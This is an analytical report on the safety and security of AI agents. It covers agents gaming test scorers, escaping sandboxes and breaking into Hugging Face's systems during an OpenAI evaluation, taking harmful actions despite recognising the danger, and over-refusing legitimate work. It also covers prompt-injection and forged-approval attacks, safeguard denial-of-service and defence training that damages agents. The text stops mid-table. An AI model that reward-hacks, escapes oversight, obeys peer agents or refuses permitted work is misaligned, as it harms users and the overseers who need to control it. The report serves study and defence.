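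In a later build of the DeepSeek model, the written reasoning included the danger in 81% to 87% of the runs that ended in harm. In one run, it included a warning that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, but the model then confirmed the scan. Only about 15% of this build's runs ended in harm, so these percentages are based on a fairly small number of failures. Written reasoning also may not accurately reflect what drove the decision.

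Zhou and colleagues then added one sentence that explicitly stated the hazard and varied where it appeared. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still made the harmful booking.

| Where the warning appears | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| In the colleague's email | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| In the user's instruction, quoting the colleague | 14.4% | 1.9% |
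| In the user's instruction, as the user's own note | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The warning worked much better in the instruction than in the email, and it made little difference whose warning it was. This is a problem for the instruction hierarchy, under which developers train models to give the text of an email no authority. An agent should ignore a supplier's orders, but it still needs to act on facts in the supplier's email. The researchers didn't test whether this training causes the difference, and one of their controls suggests that the problem extends beyond safety limits. When they replaced those with spending or entitlement limits that appeared only on screen, the same model broke them in 93% to 100% of runs.

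The leading proprietary models did much better. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs. But three of the five configurations tested completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless twins, so part of their safety came from not finishing the work. Opus 5.5 never made the harmful booking and completed 78% of the twins, while GPT-6.1-sol at its low-effort setting completed 84%. Models can therefore avoid this failure with a moderate loss of completed work, at least on these simulated booking sites.

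### One sentence in the system prompt

The owner's standing instructions can also unintentionally cause an agent to misbehave. *Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (Mouzouni, 2026) tested which kinds of sentence do this in about 10,000 trials. Seven models had to write a small program that passed a set of tests. The test software contained a deliberate flaw that let an agent get full marks without doing the work. Every system prompt told the model to respect all rules and access policies, and the 37 versions differed in one other sentence.

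In the April 2026 version of the paper, nine of the twelve kinds of wording had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Promises of a bonus, threats of dismissal, deadlines and assurances that nothing would have lasting consequences all left the rate of exploitation between 0% and 2%. Presenting the work as a puzzle raised the rate to 38–40%, and presenting it as a hacking contest raised it to 32–34%. Mouzouni calls this *goal reframing*. The model appears to treat the shortcut as part of the task, and so as something the instruction to respect the rules no longer covers.

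The null results don't rule out small effects. With 50 trials per sentence, the experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true rate of 5%, and the paper gives two different upper limits for the undetected effects, 7% and 14%. Either limit rules out an effect as large as the puzzle's. The 40% figure is also uncertain because an automated check counted any command that mentioned certain keywords, so the figure might include agents that found the shortcut but didn't use it.

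The effect also varied greatly between models. GPT-4.1 never took the shortcut in 1,850 trials, and two OpenAI models from March 2026 took it rarely or never, though the smaller one may have lacked the ability. But Claude Sonnet 4 exploited the flaw in 12 of 100 trials under an ordinary prompt when a single command was enough to expose it. An owner who wants to make a training exercise more fun could write a sentence that triggers this behaviour, and a model may take an easy enough shortcut without that sentence.

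### Turning an accident into an attack

Even rare accidents matter for security, because an attacker who learns what triggers one can try to cause it deliberately. AutoElicit suggests that finding such triggers is fairly cheap. It needs no access to a model's internals, and the 361 starting points cost a few hundred dollars to generate, though running the agents costs more. Jones and colleagues also took 117 wordings that people had verified as causing harm on Claude models and tried them on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the wordings caused harm in at least one of three runs. An attacker could therefore look for triggers on one agent and have a fair chance of using them successfully against another.

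But none of these three studies shows that the conversion works. Jones and colleagues put every wording in the user's own instruction, which an outside attacker can't write. Mouzouni mentions prompt injection as a route for goal reframing but tested the reframing only in the system prompt. An attacker's version would arrive in an email or on a web page, where it might have less effect. SEAM's warning was much less effective on the screen than in the instruction, though the same may not be true of a trigger.

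SEAM's own tasks come closest to being convertible into attacks, because the request already arrives in someone else's email. A malicious colleague who knew about the pregnancy could send the same message. The agent can't see the sender's motive, so it would presumably make the same booking. But the user has told the agent to carry out this colleague's request, and a stranger wouldn't have that advantage.

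Researchers could directly test whether an accidental failure can be turned into an attack by taking wording confirmed to cause accidental deletions, putting it in a supplier's email, and comparing the deletion rates. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to infer that it can, but the success rate is unknown.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without an outside attacker directing them.

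OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working break-in. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those appear to have been impossible.

Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. From July 8, some of them reached the public internet, where they found Hugging Face users' exposed login credentials. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

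Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR says they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks they already believed were impossible. Either way, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to damage Hugging Face.

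METR also found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". This is the same gap between recognition and action that Zhou and colleagues measured, on a much larger scale. The agents' behaviour also resembled the obedience of Ash and Jarvis, since they accepted assignments from other agents that had no authority to give them. METR's account is limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they say these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information, though the investigators state that it made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions.

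OpenAI attributes part of the behaviour to how it trained the main model, an internal research prototype. It had trained the model to be highly persistent and had sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's assistant would do something similar.

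### An intrusion without an intruder

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion and said it had told law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

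OpenAI calls the actions unintended and the behaviour misaligned. In the same report, it calls the incident the first known case of an automated agent collective "acting offensively without authorization" and draws separate lessons for security and for alignment. METR's investigators call it both a hack and a misalignment incident. Willison (2026), a software developer, files his posts about it under "accidental-cyberattacks", which describes the events quite well, though it sounds like a contradiction.

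Definitions based on intent work poorly here. Lin and colleagues define security as resilience against intentional attacks. If only humans can have such intent, Hugging Face suffered no security failure, even though someone else's agents took its credentials and code. If an agent's pursuit of a goal counts as intent, this was an attack, but so were many of the accidents that AutoElicit found, since Jones and colleagues count only harms that an agent worked towards. Lin and colleagues could reply that they classify each risk by its origin, which here is a safety failure at OpenAI. That classification is reasonable for OpenAI, but Hugging Face had to contain an intrusion before anyone knew its origin, and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI got in touch.

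The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* works better here because it defines security as resilience to technical interference, without reference to motive. By that definition, the same events were a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system harmed an outsider, and a security failure for Hugging Face. Qi and colleagues' approach gives a similar answer without the assumption of a malicious actor. Each company can then classify the incident by what happened to it or what its system did, without determining what the agents intended.

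A division into accidents and attacks also leaves out negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Nobody there wanted the break-in, but people had chances to prevent it. A firm that gives its assistant a delete tool it doesn't need likewise has a chance to prevent the harm that tool could cause.

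The most important difference from an ordinary accident may be that the agents worked around repairs, much as a human attacker would. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found on July 5 and 6 and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and had begun to reach the internet. A persistent agent that searches for weaknesses doesn't have to wait for a rare situation to occur, so its owner has to plan for the worst case even without an attacker.

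## When training an agent to be cautious makes it weaker

An owner who has to plan for the worst case will want an agent that refuses more readily. But refusing legitimate work also does harm, and an attacker can try to provoke such refusals to disrupt a firm. Some training against attacks has made models worse at ordinary tasks without making them reliably safer.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the office assistant gives every request a danger score, *s*, and refuses when the score is above a threshold, *t*. It can then make two kinds of error:

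false refusal rate = P(*s* > *t* | legitimate request)

missed attack rate = P(*s* ≤ *t* | attack)

Lowering *t* gives fewer missed attacks and more false refusals. If the scores themselves stay the same, no choice of *t* can reduce both.

The table uses invented figures. The scores of legitimate requests follow a bell curve centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of attacks follow a bell curve of the same width, centered on 2 if the signal is weak or on 4 if it is strong.

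| Threshold | False refusals | Missed attacks, weak signal | Missed attacks, strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% | 5% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 90% | 24% |

A developer who only gives more weight to harm moves up the table. Consistency training instead aims to strengthen the signal, so that a disguised request scores as high as a plain one.

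The best threshold also depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a particular request is an attack, *h* the loss if the agent carries out an attack, and *c* the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Refusing is cheaper on average when

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/(*c* + *h*)

Suppose a false refusal costs $10 of the bookkeeper's time. If a wrongly deleted record costs the firm $10,000, the assistant should refuse a deletion once the chance of an attack passes about 0.1%. If a wrongly archived record costs only $50 to restore, the assistant should refuse to archive only when that chance passes about 17%. An assistant that uses the same threshold for both actions will allow too many deletions or refuse too many archive requests.

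Since attacks are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even when the assistant is good at detecting attacks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the assistant refuses 95% of attacks and 1% of legitimate requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 attacks and refuse 999 legitimate requests. After overriding ten mistaken refusals, a bookkeeper using the assistant may well override a correct one too.

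### How small error rates add up

An agent faces this decision at every step. If it falsely refuses each step with probability *q*, and one refusal ends the task, the share of *n*-step tasks that it fails to finish is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A false refusal rate of 1% per step therefore stops about 18% of 20-step tasks, since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. A rate of 5% stops 64% of them. To lose only 1% of 20-step tasks, the firm would need a rate of about 0.05% per step. At that rate, shown in the last row of the table, even the strong signal misses 24% of attacks.

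This calculation treats the refusals as independent. If they all fell on the same few tasks, such as everything that involves payroll, a refusal rate of 1% per step might stop only 1% of tasks, but the assistant could never do those tasks. Retrying will probably get past a random refusal, but not one triggered by something in the task.

### Making legitimate work look dangerous

A *denial-of-service attack* makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users. An attacker can try to cause this by pushing a legitimate request's score above the threshold, whereas a jailbreak pushes a harmful request's score below it. Someone could disrupt the accounting firm by emailing it text that resembles an attack, much as any email that mentioned deletion would trigger the rule that stopped work. This works even if the assistant doesn't obey anything in the email.

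Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this idea on existing safeguards. They started with text that a safeguard correctly flags, and used a program to replace and delete pieces of it until the remainder was short and looked harmless to a person but still caused a refusal. Adding about 30 characters of such text to ordinary requests caused more than 97% of them to be blocked by Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. In a separate attack, they added 20 poisoned examples to a ChatGPT model's fine-tuning data, after which it refused 78% of requests.

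The first attack needed the safeguard's parameters, which Meta publishes, and a way to insert text into the user's requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest tampering with a template on the user's computer or tricking the user into downloading a malicious one, but an attacker who can do that could often do something worse than cause refusals. Against an agent, the attacker might only need to send an email or publish a web page, because the agent already reads text from strangers.

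Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, attacked the safeguards of working agents by delaying the safety check rather than provoking a refusal. Their planted text led the model that checks each action to analyse it at great length, which made the agent wait up to 148 times as long as usual. A time limit doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker bypasses the check if the agent proceeds when time runs out, and halts the work if the agent stops. The experiment doesn't show how well planted text could provoke false refusals in an agent.

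### What defence training did to small agents

Training can also damage an agent's work when nobody is attacking it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, ran small open-weight models on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with a limit of ten steps per task, and compared them with versions trained to resist prompt injection. They tested three defences:

- *StruQ* puts instructions and data between different markers and trains the model to treat them differently.
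- *SecAlign* shows the model pairs of replies and trains it to prefer the one that doesn't carry out an injected instruction.
- *Meta SecAlign*, Meta's version, adds a separate message role for untrusted input.

| Model | Defence | Failed at the first step | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 36.1% |
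| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 99.0% |

The paper's main claim is that defended models fail at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the base model. This claim is accurate to within a percentage point for StruQ and SecAlign, but wrong for Meta SecAlign. At the first step, an agent has seen only its instructions and its task, so it can't be reacting to suspicious content from a tool.

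The two failing defences did different kinds of damage. SecAlign's models refused outright. When asked to find a quarterly report, one replied that it couldn't access files, although it had tools for doing so. StruQ's models mostly produced tool calls that the software couldn't interpret, which is a loss of competence rather than over-refusal. Li and Zhao removed any leftover markers first and inspected the failures by hand, so a formatting mismatch probably isn't the explanation.

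Llama with StruQ failed at the first step 77% of the time but ran out of steps on only 20% of tasks, so it usually recovered on a later attempt. Mistral with SecAlign almost never recovered. In one task, it checked a bank balance and then refused nine times in a row to continue with the transfer.

The abstract also reports that defended models time out on 99% of tasks, compared with 13% for baselines, but those figures come from different base models. Undefended Mistral already ran out of steps on about half its tasks, so SecAlign roughly doubled its timeout rate. That increase is still severe, but much smaller than the sevenfold increase the abstract suggests.

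Li and Zhao's completion rates may include any task that the agent declared finished, even if it was done incorrectly. They count every task as either complete or out of steps, and none as finished incorrectly. They report that undefended Llama-3-8B completed 87% of the tasks, although the models in AgentDojo's original tests completed fewer than 66%. Li and Zhao also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of tool results, so the later steps weren't entirely ordinary work. They had no comparison model with the same amount of extra training on harmless data, so some of the damage may come from narrow retraining of any kind rather than from training in caution.

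### The deleted account

One of the paper's examples is a request to delete a user's account, supposedly to demonstrate the feature for quality testing. Llama-3-8B with the StruQ defense called the deletion tool, while the undefended model refused because it couldn't verify that this was a test environment or that the person had permission.

This is one case. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a later position paper by the same two researchers, claims that the defended model performs the deletion 78% of the time "across such attacks", and uses this to argue that refusal is the wrong tool for controlling actions. In the original paper, 78% is the share of social-engineering prompts in a specially selected test set that got past StruQ.

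Li and Zhao chose 160 of the 289 attacks in the set because base models refused them and defended models did not. They chose the other 129 because those attacks got past several defences. Undefended Llama-3-8B refused 83% of the set, compared with 37% for StruQ and 27% for SecAlign, but this selection almost guaranteed a large drop. Li and Zhao acknowledge that the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not how well the defences perform overall.

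Researchers tested Meta SecAlign on 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks. It refused 68.0% of the attacks, compared with 79.6% for its base model. When the researchers labelled the attacks as untrusted input, as Meta intended, SecAlign matched the base model's 79.6%, with a false refusal rate of only 3.6%. Many of the attacks were plainly harmful requests, which a defence against prompt injection isn't really meant to stop.

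In another run, which labelled tool results as untrusted, Meta SecAlign completed 89.7% of the 97 agent tasks. It gave no warnings about the attack-like phrases in those results, which Li and Zhao count as a failure to defend. That seems too harsh, because an agent that ignores a stranger's instruction and finishes the user's task has done what the user wanted, even if it doesn't mention the instruction.

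### Learning what attacks look like

Li and Zhao blame the damage on shortcuts that models learn in training. Examples of attacks tend to share superficial features, such as certain words or a position late in the prompt, and a model can learn to react to those features without learning what makes an instruction malicious. In the threshold model, this would weaken the signal, so a defended model could both miss more attacks and refuse more legitimate requests.

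In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had already tested this idea on chat prompts rather than agents. They put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt and gave it to Llama 3 and Mistral models with the StruQ or SecAlign defense. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Llama with StruQ left 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second questions unanswered. For Mistral with SecAlign, the figures were 1% and 90%.

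The paper counts as a refusal any reply from which the researchers couldn't extract an answer. Llama's second question appeared in the part of the prompt for untrusted data. The defences train a model not to take instructions from that part, so ignoring the question was arguably correct. Mistral's second question wasn't marked as untrusted data, so the Mistral result is better evidence of a shortcut. In a further test with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version answered fewer of the later questions.

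This habit would be a serious problem for the office assistant because emails and search results arrive late in the prompt. A model that ignores whatever comes last might resist a supplier's injected instruction, but it could also miss the information the bookkeeper asked for.

Li and colleagues also report that inserting a single word common in attacks raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from LakeraGuard, a separate filter that screens prompts before the model sees them. It flagged 9% of one set of harmless prompts and 59% of another set, whose prompts each contained three such words. The fine-tuned models flagged at most 16% of the second set. Because the two sets contain different prompts, comparing the same prompts with and without the words is a better test, and it showed a smaller effect. Removing the words lowered LakeraGuard's false alarms by only 11 percentage points.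 The largest reduction was 30 points, for a filter called ProtectAIv2.

It is unclear how far these findings extend. Li and Zhao expect the same mechanism in larger models, but the largest model in either study has 8 billion parameters. Meta SecAlign avoided most of the damage at that size, so the training method seems to matter as well as the model's size. Caution can also make much larger models less useful. The filter in AutoDojo's tests sharply reduced DeepSeek-v4-Pro's task completion, and the safety prompt in the fraud simulation left GPT-5.4 refusing more than half of genuine requests. But both measures act outside the model's weights, so they don't show that defence training damages large models the way it damaged Mistral.

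### What caution costs defenders

Over-refusal is especially likely in computer security, because defenders have to discuss attacks in order to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B refused 12.2% of them overall, counting replies that gave only vague advice as refusals. The refusal rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. It reached 43.8% for requests to make systems harder to attack.

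Students who said they had authorisation were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). When the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the statement itself seems to have made the models more likely to refuse. Students may also have mentioned authorisation mostly when asking for something sensitive. Distrusting such claims is reasonable, since GTG-1002 also claimed to be doing defensive testing, but it means that honest defenders can't fix the problem by explaining that they are authorised.

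These are 2024 models answering single prompts. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals would hurt an autonomous agent more because it can't rephrase its request as a person can, but they didn't test this.

In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (May 2026) tested agents built on four official models and on versions of those models that other people had altered to refuse less. In a sandbox, the agents worked on 30 authorised security tasks, such as locating a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, and confirming that a repair worked. They also did two sets of ordinary coding tasks as a control. The table shows success rates for the security tasks and one of the coding sets.

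| Model | Security, official | Security, altered | Coding, official | Coding, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The official Gemma 31B's deficit of 11 to 13 percentage points on security tasks may not be caused by refusal training, because the model never visibly refused a task. It typically read the right file and then failed to identify the faulty part, for example by naming the wrong function. Telling it that the work was authorised and defensive didn't help, with no successes in 150 runs. The gap was also larger on ordinary coding, where there was nothing to refuse.

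Editing or retraining a model to change how readily it refuses can change its other abilities too, so the altered models differ from the originals in more than refusal. Tool errors caused the altered Llama to fail in 124 of 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the official version, so the alteration seems to have broken its tool use. The official Gemma 31B, by contrast, failed all 50 runs of a smaller test under strict formatting rules, while its altered version had one such failure. Software with looser formatting rules removed those errors, but the gap in success between the two versions remained. David and Gervais therefore treat the altered models as useful probes and not as a clean causal test of refusal training.

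The study leaves uncertain how much cautious training would hinder defenders. No version of either Gemma model solved a task that required proof that a flaw could be triggered or that a repair had worked, so a defender would have had to do that work, the hardest part of the job, whichever version they used. The study does show that counting only refusals can miss most of an agent's failures, since the Gemma 31B agents failed almost every task without refusing any.

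### What refusal training prevents

The same experiment contains some evidence in favour of caution. The altered Gemma 26B took unsafe actions, such as trying to leave the sandbox or contact outside systems, in 5.3% of its security runs, while the official version took none. The evidence is weak, because this comparison has the same weaknesses as the comparison of success rates and neither version of Gemma 31B did anything unsafe.

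The evidence from chat is better. Harmlessness training made Bai and colleagues' models much harder to provoke into harmful responses, and GPT-4 and Claude answered almost none of the undisguised harmful requests in Wei and colleagues' test. Many people who want something harmful simply ask for it, and refusal training stops most of them.

The deleted account may be another example. Meta had trained Llama-3-8B with human feedback before StruQ was added, and that training probably taught it to question the request. If so, StruQ, a narrow defence against injection, weakened a safeguard from ordinary safety training. This is a reason to retest an agent on harmful requests as well as normal work after adding any defence.

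Refusal training may protect agents less than these chat results suggest, as the browser test of GPT-4o showed. The accounting firm could test its assistant in a simulated copy of the firm's system, giving it a month of real tasks mixed with some plainly harmful requests and counting how many of each it refuses.

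## Whether an agent can be both useful and hard to manipulate

Better training may let cautious agents do some of the work they now leave undone. Two papers from 2026 argue that training cannot remove the trade-off entirely, because an agent often lacks a fact it needs to make the right decision. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) identifies that fact as whether a claim in a message is true. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, a position paper (Li and Zhao, 2026), identifies it as how much authority the user has granted.

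### Five parameters of one email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, which holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to any action that an agent takes because of something it has read.

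Suppose a client's finance director emails the accounting firm and asks it to send the client's latest accounts to a bank. She adds that the firm's manager approved this yesterday. Five parameters describe the request:

- the *sender*, who originated it (the finance director, or someone posing as her)
- the *receiver*, who gets the result (the bank)
- the *subject*, whose data or interests are at stake (the client)
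- the *information type*, meaning the data or action involved (emailing a set of accounts)
- the *transmission principle*, the condition that would authorise it (the manager's approval)

The office assistant should send the accounts if the manager approved, but sending them without his approval is a leak, and the email reads the same in both cases.

This is why Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reject the usual description of prompt injection as an instruction hidden in data. The email makes a claim that may be false, but it contains no hidden instruction. An assistant that ignored everything in emails would be safe from that claim but would also ignore genuine approvals.

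They redescribe familiar attacks as false values for one of the parameters. Text that imitates a system message gives a false sender, and an order to disregard earlier instructions falsely claims authorisation. Almost any attack would fit this scheme, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory. The theory is more useful for its prediction that attackers will turn to ordinary-sounding false claims as models learn to recognise crude injections. The frequent social engineering in the LLMail-Inject contest is consistent with this prediction.

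### Why a fixed rule makes mistakes

The main argument has four steps:

1. Some actions are appropriate only if a particular claim is true.
2. An attacker can make the same claim falsely.
3. When the agent has to decide, it can't tell the true claim from the false one.
4. Any fixed rule therefore treats the two alike, and either blocks some genuine requests or carries out some forged ones.

Even when an agent has identified every parameter correctly, it still has to judge whether the action serves legitimate interests. A sender might write that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today. That is a good reason to confirm if it is true, but an attacker could invent it.

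The paper's proof compares two states of the world. In *w*⁺ the action is appropriate, and in *w*⁻ an attacker has produced the same appearance. *O*(*w*) is everything the agent can observe, including the results of any checks. If *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻), the agent must act with the same probability, *p*, in both states, so

P(carries out the forged request) + P(blocks the genuine request) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

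If an assistant cannot tell forged emails requesting the accounts from genuine ones, and it sends the accounts in response to 90% of them, it will comply with 90% of the forged requests and refuse 10% of the genuine ones. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

The proof is correct but nearly trivial, so the argument depends on the third step. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that two such states exist in every deployment, and that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. They are pessimistic because they also judge that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each way of checking covers only some of them.

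The two error rates also don't account for how often requests are forged. If forgeries are rare, the firm might accept an assistant that always complies with requests to confirm a meeting, but not one that always complies with requests for payment. The firm can't rely on forgeries staying rare, though, because the attacker decides how many to send.

### An assistant that replies without permission

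To test current defences, the researchers generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in one clause. One version claims that somebody has already authorised the recipient's assistant to act. The neutral version makes no such claim, though it may say that an automated reply would be fine. An email assistant then handled each message under one of two mandates. Under the restrictive mandate, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. Under the permissive mandate, the user told it to reply.

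The table shows how often the assistant sent an email. SecAlign-70B is the Llama model after Meta's training against prompt injection.

| Model | Restrictive, neutral email | Restrictive, claimed authority | Permissive, neutral email | Permissive, claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Under the restrictive mandate, the false claim of authority raised the rate of unauthorised replies by only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign, so most of those replies had nothing to do with forged permission. The models didn't lack information either, because the user's mandate was in the prompt. These figures are better evidence that the models judged poorly about a mandate they had been given than of the dilemma in the proof.

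The system prompt probably contributed, because it let the assistant send mail when this was "appropriate", which could depend on common communication norms as well as the user's instructions. Many people would consider a brief acknowledgement harmless under that rule. But Llama had the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why SecAlign sent mail about 35 points more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training suppressed reactions to typical injection wording, or was based on a simpler setting in which no outside content should lead to action. Neither idea clearly explains why the model became more likely to send mail.

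In another test, both models had to summarise emails containing 4,300 injections from LLMail-Inject and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent any mail. Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections, but SecAlign flagged 54.6%. The user had asked for warnings, so SecAlign's missing warnings were a failure. A firm that relied on SecAlign would have been safe from these emails but often unaware that someone was attacking it.

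The researchers also tested two of Meta's injection filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on the paired emails. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the filters scored between 0.43 and 0.59. The test design made this result almost certain, because the filters were given only the email, without the user's mandate, and the researchers had excluded the wording that such filters are trained to detect. A claim of authorisation is an attack only if it is false, which a filter can't determine from the email alone.

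### Forged approval and ways to check it

An automated attacker that rewrote its emails after each failure got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios with a restrictive mandate, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both attacker and assistant, and the attacker had access to the assistant's system prompt. The attacker had three runs of up to 15 attempts in each scenario, and its first attempt worked in 61.4% of cases.

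The most common method was to fabricate an earlier message from the user. The assistant dismissed a stranger's claim that the user had approved something, but accepted the same approval when it appeared to come from the user. The researchers then sent the best of these emails, unchanged, to other models. The success rate was highest on Gemini 3 Pro, at 92.6%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 89.3% and GPT-5.4 at 63.3%.

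In a second experiment, the attacker could appeal only to people's interests and could not claim any prior agreement. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate reached 79.0% on GPT-5.2, but some of the successful emails broke the rule by claiming the user's consent, so the researchers treat that figure as qualitative.

An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email at all, so the 96.7% success rate doesn't measure how often an attacker could steal a client list. The attacker also had up to 45 attempts per scenario, and a real recipient might notice that many strange emails.

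More importantly, the third step of the argument held here because of how the researchers built the test. They gave the assistant tools for sending mail but no way to check who had written a quoted message. They also instructed it not to ask the user once it judged that sending was appropriate. Yet a message falsely attributed to the user is one of the easier forgeries to detect, because the firm's mail server has a copy of everything the bookkeeper sent. The paper lists cryptographic signatures, outside records and questions to the user as ways to resolve the ambiguity.

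Such checks reduce the number of cases in which the agent can't tell a forgery from the real thing, but they won't eliminate them. A manager who approves something by phone leaves no record, and an accomplice who controls the manager's account can confirm a false story, as in the hardest fraud simulations of He and colleagues.

Seeing normal requests first can also make an agent harder to manipulate. In 300 further scenarios, a user put someone else in charge of a limited kind of work, and that person then requested something outside it. With no earlier requests, three frontier models complied 30% to 36% of the time. After one to ten legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-5.4. The models still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests, so the extra information made them harder to mislead with little or no loss of usefulness.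 However, an attacker who shaped those early requests could teach an agent the wrong limits.

Stating the limits plainly worked better still. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a permitted internal task with a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for Claude and GPT-5.4 and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

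### Judging an action by its authority

Li and Zhao reach a similar conclusion from a different premise. They argue that in chat the harm is in the text, so a model can learn from examples which text to withhold, but the harm from an action depends on whether it stays within the authority the user granted. A command to delete a record, for example, contains no harmful words. Whether it does harm depends on whose record it is and who asked for the deletion, neither of which is in the command.

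The premise about chat is slightly too strong, because the harm from text can also depend on context. The toxic examples in Wu and colleagues' classifier test were appropriate for one purpose and harmful for another. But the harm from actions depends on context much more, so the argument about actions still holds.

If auth(*a*) is the authority that an action *a* uses and *A* is the authority the user granted, Li and Zhao call an agent's behaviour *action alignment* when it meets three conditions:

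- *competence*: the action accomplishes what the user intended
- *restraint*: auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, so the action uses no more authority than the user granted
- *resistance*: the action does not serve an adversary's instruction

The usual refusal score, by contrast, gives credit for refusing malicious requests and complying with harmless ones. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the office assistant to archive one client's old drafts.

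| What the assistant does | Competence | Restraint | Resistance | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives the drafts with access to that folder only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
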